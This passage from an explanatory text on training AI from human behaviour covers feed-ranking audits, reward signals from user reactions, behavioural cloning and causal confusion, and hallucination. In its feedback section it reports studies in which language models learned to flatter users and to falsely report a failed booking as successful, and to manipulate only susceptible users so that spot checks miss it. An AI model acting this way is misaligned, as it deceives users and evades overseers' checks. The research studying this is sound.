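The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real platforms are in the third row. It also explicitly assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. That is easy to accept for crisps, but less obvious for someone who says in a survey that she wants documentaries and happily watches football every night.

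### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether people's behaviour differs from their stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each user, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

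Twitter's algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. Comparing the tweets it chose with recent tweets from the accounts a person follows mostly controls for whether that person follows angry accounts, but not fully, because the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the chronological tweets typically varied. According to the study's preprint of the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

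Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). But Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

An audit of the same platform, by then renamed X, supports the finding with a different measure. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to score the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the algorithm promoted tended slightly to conflict with users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

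People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted those values much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. People often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded. If each reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and all other engagement had the same weight as a like, replies would count for about twice as much as everything else combined.

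This would explain how an algorithm could learn to show people what they object to, but the evidence is thin. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, probably including about 65 replies, and they say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

### What people say they want

One response is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting about twenty tweets per user according to whether the user said she wanted to see them. The resulting timelines contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's, almost entirely because the re-sorting removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the attacks without filling the timeline with tweets from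 the reader's own side.

The pool had only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. Still, the result shows that people can want one-sided content on reflection as well as on impulse.

Stated preferences have other faults. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over answers, because people may not do what they say and may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. People also tire of surveys, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out that their respondents did. Answering a survey also interrupts people, whereas the students in the eye-tracking experiments produced their clicks with no extra effort.

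*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, who saw unrealised potential in surveys and similar signals but named the quantity and quality of the data as barriers. Many platforms train a model on the few survey answers they have to predict what other users would say, and the participants agreed that using these predictions can bring users back more often. The prediction for someone who never answers a survey has to come largely from her behaviour, so this method combines survey answers with behavioural data.

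### Users' reactions to a chatbot's answers

Developers of language models can collect reactions in the same way. Jiang and colleagues, at the Chinese search company Baidu, showed a language model's answers above the ordinary search results and gathered about 100,000 examples, each with a query, an answer and what users did next. Every answer appeared in the same place, so position could not make one answer look better than another.

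Unlike paid annotators, search users rarely compare two answers to the same question, because many queries never recur and each person sees only one answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two methods. In one, they trained a model to predict users' reactions to a single answer and used it as a reward model. In the other, they described the reaction in words and gave it to the language model along with the query, so that the model learned what kind of answer goes with which reaction. They used a second model to distinguish the resulting combinations of query, answer and reaction from real ones. When the language model is in use, the developer asks it for an answer that goes with the best reaction.

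Turning several kinds of behaviour into one number requires decisions that no user made. Jiang and colleagues describe views and clicks as good signs, but their combined score is

(likes − dislikes) / (views + clicks)

Suppose an answer has 20 likes, 5 dislikes, 100 views and 50 clicks. Its score is 0.10. With 200 clicks instead of 50, the score would be 0.05. In practice the counts are compressed first, which changes these numbers, but more clicks still lower the score. The formula in effect measures approval per exposure, which is sensible, but a popular answer therefore needs more likes to get the same score.

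They used deliberate judgements from paid annotators and GPT-4 to check what the model had learned from behaviour, and they report that the methods worked.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged doubtful plans, and withdrew it within days. In its published account, the company listed several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

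Some invented numbers show how an extra signal can do this. Suppose that the main reward model scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, while a model trained on users' ratings scores it 0.5 points above. If the developer adds the second score with weight w, the flattering answer gains

−0.3 + 0.5w

which is negative for w = 0.5 and positive for w = 0.7. Using the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, and a model that starts out flattering in 20 per cent of its answers, the share falls to 13 per cent in the first case and rises to 29 per cent in the second. Neither reward model has changed.

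OpenAI did not say that the ratings alone caused the problem, and paid raters can also teach a model to flatter. The update did well in trials with users, but the company's measures in those trials included the same kind of ratings, and a test that uses the same signal as the training is unlikely to reveal a fault in that signal. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

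In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users, for instance by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. When only a small minority of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Averaging rewards across users favours selective manipulation. A model that manipulated everybody would lose approval from most users, but one that manipulates only susceptible users gains their approval without losing anyone else's. The selective model would also look harmless in most spot checks. Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, so the experiments show that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in products.

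### Accepted suggestions, edits and follow-up messages

A user's reactions may be more trustworthy than ratings if they require her to give something up, or if she needs them for her own work. For example, if a programmer's editor suggests a wrong next line of code, she will probably reject it, because otherwise her program may not run.

Suppose a developer trains a suggestion model with a reward of 1 for an accepted suggestion, −c for a dismissed one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is P, suggesting something is worthwhile when

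P − c(1 − P) > 0, or P > c/(1 + c)

With c = 0.25, the model learns to make a suggestion only when the predicted chance of acceptance is above 20%. The developer's choice of c therefore determines how often the model interrupts programmers, although the programmers decide which suggestions to accept.

Accepting suggested code is only a proxy for its quality. A programmer may accept ten lines because fixing them is quicker than typing them, then delete eight. The tool's developer can wait and check how much remains, but code that is still there after an hour may contain a fault nobody has noticed.

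An edit contains more information than an acceptance. If someone changes a drafted email before sending it, the developer gets a preference label that ranks the edited version above the draft, and can also see which words the person changed. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe a tool that learns to combine data from different sources better by using people's corrections to data tables, such as an added or removed row. In that study, people made fewer errors when the tool learned from their corrections than when they gave explicit feedback, although an awkward feedback form may explain part of the difference.

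An edit can reflect something the model could not have known. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" after a phone call doesn't show that the draft was badly written. A draft sent unchanged may have been excellent, or the sender may have been in a hurry.

People often criticise an answer in their next message without being asked, as in "No, I meant the Python version". Such a message contains both a judgement and an explanation. To turn these messages into labels, developers must identify which ones are complaints and what each complaint is about, and they usually use another language model to do this. Liu, Zhang and Choi found in 2025 that using the content of such messages, and not just whether the user seemed unhappy, improved a model's answers to short, carefully written questions but not to longer, more complicated ones.

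They also found that the value of a follow-up depended heavily on the quality of the user's first request. That makes sense because if the first request never mentioned Python, the complaint corrects the request more than the answer. A model trained to avoid such complaints would have to guess what people forgot to say.

### Recording the screen, mouse and keyboard

A computer-using agent is a model that operates programs as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. One way to train it is behavioural cloning, which uses the screen as the input and the next click or keystroke as the label.

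The internet has a great many videos of people using computers, but a video shows what happened on the screen without recording which keys the person pressed. OpenAI's Video PreTraining, published in 2022, filled in the missing labels for the video game Minecraft:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded the screen, their keystrokes and their mouse movements.
2. The researchers used this small set to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at a stretch of video and infers the player's action at each moment.
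3. They ran this model on a much larger collection of Minecraft videos from the internet, giving each frame an inferred action as its label.
4. They trained a second model by behavioural cloning on the newly labelled videos. This one sees only the past, and predicts what the player will do next.

The two models answer different questions:

inverse dynamics: P(action at time t | frames before and after t)

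behavioural cloning: P(action at time t | frames up to t)

Identifying a player's action from the frames before and after it is much easier than predicting her next action. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever her reason. Predicting that she is about to turn left requires some idea of what she is trying to do. Identifying actions therefore needs relatively few examples, and the large collection is available for learning to predict them. Barnes and colleagues similarly used later information when they labelled a road image with the route the car went on to take.

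The cloned model learned to gather wood and make simple tools. After further training with reinforcement learning, it could make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player a long sequence of steps. The model had learned common habits of play from the videos, and the reward strengthened those that led to the pickaxe.

The labels in this method depend both on players who uploaded videos of their games, most of them presumably with no thought of training a model, and on contractors who supplied the link between what appears on a screen and what a hand does. If the contractors never used a particular control, the inverse dynamics model would have little basis for recognising it in anyone else's video.

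This inference is harder with office software than with a game. When someone copies a line of text, the screen may not change until she pastes it, perhaps minutes later in another program. She may also have used either a keyboard shortcut or a menu, with the same result. Software that records the screen and the inputs together removes the need to guess, so developers have a reason to record people at work instead of collecting videos.

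Such a recording could come from contractors who perform set tasks or from employees doing their ordinary jobs. A contractor told to book an imaginary trip produces a clean example with a known goal, but works more like an annotator and may take the route they think is wanted. A recording of an employee's day captures work toward real goals, but it also includes interruptions, private messages and passwords, and the keystrokes don't show where one task ends and the next begins.

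Suppose an accounts clerk opens an invoice, looks at it for twenty seconds, checks a colleague's message and then clicks "Approve". In a recording used to train an agent, the label for the invoice screen is the click on "Approve". The twenty seconds of reading appear only as a still screen and a motionless mouse. The agent can learn to check for a message before approving only if its input goes back far enough to include the clerk doing so.

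## When the record leaves out why the person acted

A recording of the accounts clerk's screen may contain the invoice and her click but not the message that persuaded her to approve it. A model trained on such recordings may still predict her clicks quite well, perhaps from the size of the invoice, and then approve invoices she would have stopped.

A person takes an action A because of causes C, while the model receives an input X. The loss is low for any function of X that predicts A, whether or not the function uses C. Sometimes X contains an effect of the action, or something that merely accompanies it, and the model relies on that. Sometimes X lacks one of the causes, so no function of X can fully reproduce what the person did. A developer can hide a misleading input from the model, but usually has to record more data to capture a missing cause.

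### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking very accurately from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network never starts braking. Researchers call this failure causal confusion. If the developer covers the dashboard in the images, the same kind of network has to use what is in the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives better despite having less information.

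Testing on held-back recordings doesn't reveal the problem. In an invented example, a camera takes ten pictures a second, and in every 50 seconds of driving the driver brakes once, for five seconds. Her action changes only twice in those 500 pictures, when she presses the brake and when she releases it. A model that always repeats her previous action is therefore right for 498 of the 500 pictures, or 99.6 per cent. A model that bases its action on the road ahead and is right 98 per cent of the time scores lower on every recording of her driving. But when the repeating model drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, so it starts with the brake off and never brakes.

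Causal inference has a notation for the difference. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If an experimenter wired the light to a switch and turned it on at random moments, the driver would ignore it, so

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

where "do" means that someone sets the light from outside instead of observing it. Once the model is driving, its own actions determine when the light is on, and the relationship between the light and the driver's braking no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, predicting the expert's actions correctly after such interventions requires finding the true causes.

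They tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but added the previous action to one network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the picture. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action was better at predicting actions held back from training, but played worse. Programs generated the demonstrations, so these experiments concern imitation in general, not people's habits.

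De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the actions in held-back recordings better than one that didn't. But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also collided more often, though those figures varied widely. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does worse on held-back recordings too.

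### Finding out what the person used

If the input has n separate factors, each of which may or may not have influenced the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any of these sets by hiding a random selection of factors each time and giving the network a list of those that remain. They then search for the right set in one of two ways.

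One way to identify the right causes is to ask the expert. The researchers let the network act, pick out the situations where its actions differ most depending on which set of causes it uses, and ask the expert what to do there. In the dashboard light example, one such situation would be a pedestrian stepping out while the light is off. The other way is trial and error. The network uses one set of causes for a whole episode, and the researchers record the total reward. A regression then weights each factor by the rewards of the episodes that used it, and later trials favour factors with high weights. This avoids testing every set, which would be impractical for Pong, where 30 factors allow over a billion sets.

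Trial and error closed most of the gap on the hill and hopping tasks within tens of episodes. In two of the three games, it matched a network that had never received the misleading number. Asking the expert helped on the hill and hopping tasks but not in the games. The method also depends on having separate factors, and performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed them together in the hill task. Outside a simulator, a car using trial and error would also have to act on wrong sets of causes to find out that they were wrong.

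Later work tries to reduce these demands. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading factor is the previous action, which makes it possible to train entirely from existing recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead control the state in which each demonstration begins, because an input that an experimenter has just set cannot be an effect of anything the expert did earlier. Their method does not require questioning the expert. They tested it on two simple simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a robot arm.

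A recording of the person's eyes offers more direct evidence of what she used. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's gaze through 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. The person's action remains the label, and the gaze supplies a second term in the loss:

loss = error in the action + λ × mismatch between the network's activity and the person's gaze

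To calculate the mismatch, the researchers make a map of the picture that is brightest where the person is looking and fainter where she looked just before and after. They compare it with a map of where the network's internal activity is strongest. The constant λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The network needs the gaze recordings only during training.

The method scored on average 27.1 per cent higher than plain behavioural cloning in games with the previous action printed on the screen. In the ordinary versions the average gain was 13.0 per cent, although the method scored slightly lower than plain cloning in three of the 15 games. In simulated driving, on tasks chosen because they might cause confusion, the gain was 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on new ones. The abstract's much larger figures, 179 and 76 per cent, compare the method's gain over plain cloning with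 the gains of other methods.

People rarely look at a meaningless number in the corner of a screen, so gaze data works well for training a network to ignore it. Gaze data works less well when the misleading information has no particular location. For example, a network that receives several frames in a row can infer the previous action from how the whole scene has moved, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for this. Gaze also does not always follow the causes of an action, since drivers look at advertisements and notice cars without looking directly at them.

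### Labels that respond to the future

Many driving models learn to output the next few seconds of driving instead of a single action. Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light, and a picture is taken one second before it turns green. If the label covers the next two seconds, it includes her pulling away, even though the picture shows a red light. A model trained on enough such pictures learns that cars at red lights sometimes set off.

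In *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Chang, Kim and colleagues propose correcting the labels. Their program finds moments when the light facing the car turns green, or when a stationary car goes from braking to accelerating. It then replaces the labels for a fixed interval before each moment with full braking and no movement.

In a simulator, the average driving score rose from 72.99 to 87.18 out of 100. Chang and colleagues describe this as an improvement of approximately 14 per cent, but it is a gain of 14.19 points, or about 19 per cent of the starting score. The score also rose from 37.9 to 55.09 in a scenario that tests motorway driving, merging and lane changes, where corrected labels for stationary cars seem unlikely to help much, so some of the improvement may have another cause. Some may also be due to chance, because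 each scenario's score is an average of only three runs.

The input here lacks a cause of the driver's action, a green light that the camera has not filmed yet. Chang and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, although the input contains no misleading effect of the action. They can repair the labels because they know what the missing cause was and when it occurred.

### A siren the camera cannot record

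Often nobody knows. Suppose a camera without a microphone records 10,000 approaches to a green light. On 100 of them, the driver hears an ambulance that is still out of sight, and brakes. On the rest she drives through. These numbers are invented, and to keep things simple, the pictures give no clue to the siren. The best prediction from a picture x is then

P(brake | x) = P(siren | x) × 1 + P(no siren | x) × 0 = 0.01

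If the car always takes the most likely action, it never brakes for an ambulance. If it instead brakes at random with probability 0.01, it brakes on about 100 of the next 10,000 approaches, but a siren is sounding on only about one of those 100. A hundred times as many recordings would make the estimate of 0.01 more precise but wouldn't change how the car behaves.

In practice the pictures may contain clues to the siren. Cars ahead may pull over because their drivers hear it, and a model that brakes when they do will behave sensibly on a busy road but fail to brake for the ambulance on an empty one. If most of the sirens were near a hospital, the model might instead learn to brake outside hospitals.

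Real driving data often leaves out the causes of drivers' actions. Ruan and Di (2022) write in *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* that NGSIM and highD, two collections of traffic recordings, don't properly record vehicles' tail lights and turn signals. If a driver slows down because the car in the next lane is signalling, the recording shows her slowing down for no visible reason.

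Ruan and Di give a small example in which a missing cause halves a model's reward. Let H be 0 or 1 depending on recent events, and let U be 0 or 1 depending on whether the road is slippery, each with even odds. The model receives only S, which is 1 if H and U differ and 0 if they match. The right action always equals H. A driver who remembers H earns the full reward of 1. But S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever H is, so it gives no information about H, and the model does no better than chance, earning 0.5 on average.

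They also prove that, for some patterns of hidden causes, two different worlds can produce identical records even though no single way of acting matches the driver's performance in both. More records of the same kind cannot help a developer tell those worlds apart. In other cases, the developer can make up for the missing information by giving the model the previous situation and action along with the current situation.

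That advice can be right even though de Haan and colleagues' networks did worse when they received the previous action. In Ruan and Di's example, the driver's previous action carries information about earlier events that affect her choice, whereas in the dashboard example it predicts the next action only because braking lasts for several pictures. A developer therefore cannot decide whether to include the past just by checking whether it improves prediction. Ruan and Di also let the model act, rather than relying on plain behavioural cloning, and train it until a second network has difficulty telling its behaviour from the driver's. This may expose a model that merely repeats itself.

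### What the annotator knows

When an annotator writes an answer to a factual question, one cause of her answer is her own knowledge, which the model's input does not include. Some researchers have suggested that this teaches language models to invent facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trace the idea to several people, among them Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman in 2023. The argument has three premises:

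1. The annotator's answers include facts that the model did not learn in pretraining.
2. Fine-tuning rewards the model for giving those answers anyway.
3. The model carries over to other questions a habit of giving specific answers without any basis for them.

Annotators surely know things that a model cannot recall, and the loss rewards the model for matching their answers. Experiments are needed to show whether the model carries this habit of answering without knowing over to new questions. If it does, the opposite error is possible too, because an annotator who writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered would teach it to withhold facts.

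Gekhman and colleagues used short questions built from a database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first checked which questions a Google model could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly drawn ones. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set.

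The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on held-back questions peaked, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, they did a lot of harm. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5 per cent of test questions correctly at the early stopping point, and 25.8 per cent once it had learned its whole training set. On questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that had not appeared in the training data. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis.

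In another test, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals. The model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong, so training with refusals led to about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones.

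The experiment used one model and answers from a database, so it does not test annotators directly. It also measures whether a model gets wrong what it used to get right, which could happen without the model having a habit of inventing answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught models the countries of made-up places. Some had names like "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real place names, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The facts were all equally new, so if answering without a basis caused the damage, both kinds of name should have led to about the same amount of it.

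After a million new facts with realistic names, accuracy on questions about real places had dropped 39 points from its peak, but with random identifiers the drop never exceeded 4 points. With 10,000 new facts, the researchers also tried names in which random characters replaced one or two pieces. Accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, with larger drops for names whose internal representation in the model was closer to that of real cities.

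This is good evidence for interference, but a habit could also transfer more readily between similar questions. A model that learns to make up countries for "Loc_fcfb46ee" may not do the same for Milan. A second result is harder to explain by habit. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, it still learned nearly all the new facts, and its loss of accuracy on old ones fell from about 15 points to 2. Neither result shows how fine-tuning changes the model's responses to questions it could never answer, and the original argument was mostly about those.

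In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination without appealing to annotators. A pretrained model has to produce plausible text, and for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, no pattern distinguishes a true statement from a false one. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

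Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above c/(1 + c). A similar threshold applies to suggestions in a programmer's editor. On this account, the people who write the marking rules influence whether models guess, even if every annotator's answer is correct.

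The explanations are compatible, and a result from Gekhman and colleagues bears on how much annotators' extra knowledge matters. They trained one model only on facts it could already recall reliably. It still got more than 99 per cent of the test questions on unknown facts wrong, presumably because it had never seen an example of declining to answer. Limiting annotators to what a model already knows may protect its existing knowledge, but it doesn't teach the model when to answer "I don't know". To teach that, someone has to choose examples of "I don't know" according to what the model, rather than the annotator, can recall.

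### When the model's actions determine its next input

In behavioural cloning, a model's mistakes can lead it into situations missing from the person's recordings, as with ALVINN, and it may make more mistakes there. A language model's mistakes also become part of its input.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the model's average error rate in situations that the expert reaches. Until its first mistake, the model is in situations that the expert would also have reached. After that, in the worst case, it never recovers and pays the full cost at every remaining step. If εₜ is the chance of an error at step t, the extra cost is at most

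ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1

The error rates add up to Tε, and each mistake can add at most T to the total, so the total is at most T²ε. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, this is 10. If each mistake affected only one step, the total would be 0.1. The total reaches 10 only if all the errors come at the first step. If they are spread evenly, the same sum gives about 5.

A car that can correct its mistakes does far better than the worst case. If it recovers within three steps, the extra loss is at most about 0.3. Pomerleau's shifted images and Nvidia's side cameras reduced this loss by supplying examples of how to recover from a few chosen errors.

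DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects examples of recovery from the errors that the model actually makes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. The procedure is:

1. Train a model on recordings of the person.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the person what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the training set, retrain on everything, and repeat.

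If the person could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε instead of T²ε, where ε now measures errors in the situations the model reaches. DAgger can also correct causal confusion. When the confused model lets the car roll towards a pedestrian with the dashboard light off, the person labels the picture "brake", which adds examples to the training set where the light is off but braking is correct.

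With DAgger, the driver becomes an annotator who answers questions about situations instead of driving through them. This can take a lot of her time. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds of answers for the hill task and tens of thousands for the hopping robot to match their own method. Letting an unfinished model drive is also dangerous outside a simulator. And DAgger doesn't supply missing causes. If the person labels silent video, she won't hear the siren either, so her answers will fit the model's input but won't train it to stop for the ambulance.

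Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can work better than the T²ε bound suggests. In the simplest case, a driver always does the same thing in the same situation, and a developer must choose among a million candidate models, one of which matches the driver exactly. Suppose another candidate departs from the driver's choices at some point on 2 per cent of trips. The chance that it matches the driver throughout 1,000 recorded trips is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about one in 600 million. Even among a million candidates, it is very unlikely that any this bad would match every recorded trip.

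The calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps in a trip. If the chosen model departs from the driver on at most 2 per cent of trips, and a departure adds a penalty of at most T, the average extra penalty is at most 0.02T, which grows in proportion to the length of the trip, not to its square. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, because longer trips supply more labels and the error rate per step falls accordingly. Foster and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks trained with the logarithmic loss. They also show that, without further assumptions about the candidates, asking the expert for more labels during training cannot improve on this bound in general.

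Counting errors by trip also shows the flaw in the model that repeats the driver's last action. The model is right for 99.6 per cent of the pictures, but it makes at least one error on every trip in which she starts to brake. This agrees with the experiments in which more demonstrations eventually helped some of the confused networks to catch up.

The result assumes that one of the candidates can reproduce the expert's choices from the inputs it receives. No candidate without a microphone can reproduce the choices of the driver who brakes for a siren, however many trips the developer records.

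## Whether a model repeats the mistakes of the people it learned from

Even when a model's input lacks nothing and the model matches people well, a problem remains, because people brake too late, misread questions and lose chess games they should have won. A common argument concludes that a model trained on such records can be no better than the people in them:

1. Training makes a model match what people did.
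2. People make mistakes.
3. A model that matches people therefore makes their mistakes, about as often as they do.
4. So it cannot do the task better than they can.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose k people face the same situations and a model learns their behaviour perfectly. The probability it gives to each action is then the average of theirs:

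P(action | situation) = [P₁(action | situation) + … + Pₖ(action | situation)] / k

If the program draws its actions at random from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the k people's scores. That average may be higher than the weaker people's scores, but it cannot exceed the best person's.

The proof does not cover a program that always takes the most likely action. In the stop-sign example, a car using that rule learned from drivers who stopped on one in five approaches, and it never stopped. The same rule produces a model that outperforms everyone it learned from when their mistakes are of a different kind. A developer can also try to infer people's goals instead of matching their actions.

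### When mistakes cancel

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

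The result depends heavily on people's errors being independent. Suppose that on 80 per cent of questions each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right, while the other 20 per cent involve a common misconception and each person has only a 20 per cent chance. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, as before, so the accuracy of a small panel doesn't reveal the problem. But a majority of 101 is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more people doesn't help, because the majority is almost always wrong on the questions that involve a misconception.

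When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if far fewer than half of people give it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts who wrote about it. Each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, so on a typical question about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. A small language model fine-tuned on their writing was right over 80 per cent of the time when it always chose its most likely answer. When it instead drew answers at random according to its probabilities, accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent, as the proof predicts.

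The researchers had made the experts' errors independent. They point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, but that a model can still do well in another way, if people write more about what they know. Say that one lawyer and nine other people discuss contract law, and the nine all believe the same myth. If everyone writes equally often, nine out of ten posts repeat the myth. If the lawyer writes 20 posts for every post by each of the others, 20 out of 29 posts are correct, and the truth becomes the majority view. The model in effect counts posts rather than people, so it also gives more weight to someone who is wrong but posts very often.

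### A vote that nobody held

A developer who has annotators' answers can take a majority vote directly. A model trained on behaviour has only its fitted probabilities, but these average over the people in the data, so its most likely action is the one that would win a vote among them.

A setting called temperature, τ, usually controls how strongly a program favours the most likely action. The program raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If players choose a good move 40 per cent of the time and each of three bad moves 20 per cent of the time, the program plays the good move 57 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and more than 99 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1.

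Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using a collection of about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the site's average rating at 1525, with only 5 per cent of players below 1000. The models received the written moves and the result of each game, but not the rules or a picture of the board.

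With τ at 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, though elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for the model trained on the weakest players. They rated each model through 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points for the average move, but by more than 5 points for some. The share of moves that Stockfish ranked best rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away her queen. If most other weak players would not have made that blunder, the model at low temperature chooses a more common move instead.

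The votes can all come from one person, as long as that person's mistakes are scattered across different moves. Zhang and colleagues also prove that always taking the most likely action improves on a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. As evidence, they report that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data sets that included stronger players. However, they compared only three data sets, and their measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. The other two models also ended up at about 1500, so a network of this size playing without a board may be unable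 to get much beyond that level whatever it learns from. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The theory also assumes that all the players face the same positions. After about 15 moves, almost every chess position is new, so the data contains no human moves for it. The network must be carrying over what players did in positions it represents as similar, which the proof does not cover. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the effect removes errors. They say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

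### A model built to make people's mistakes
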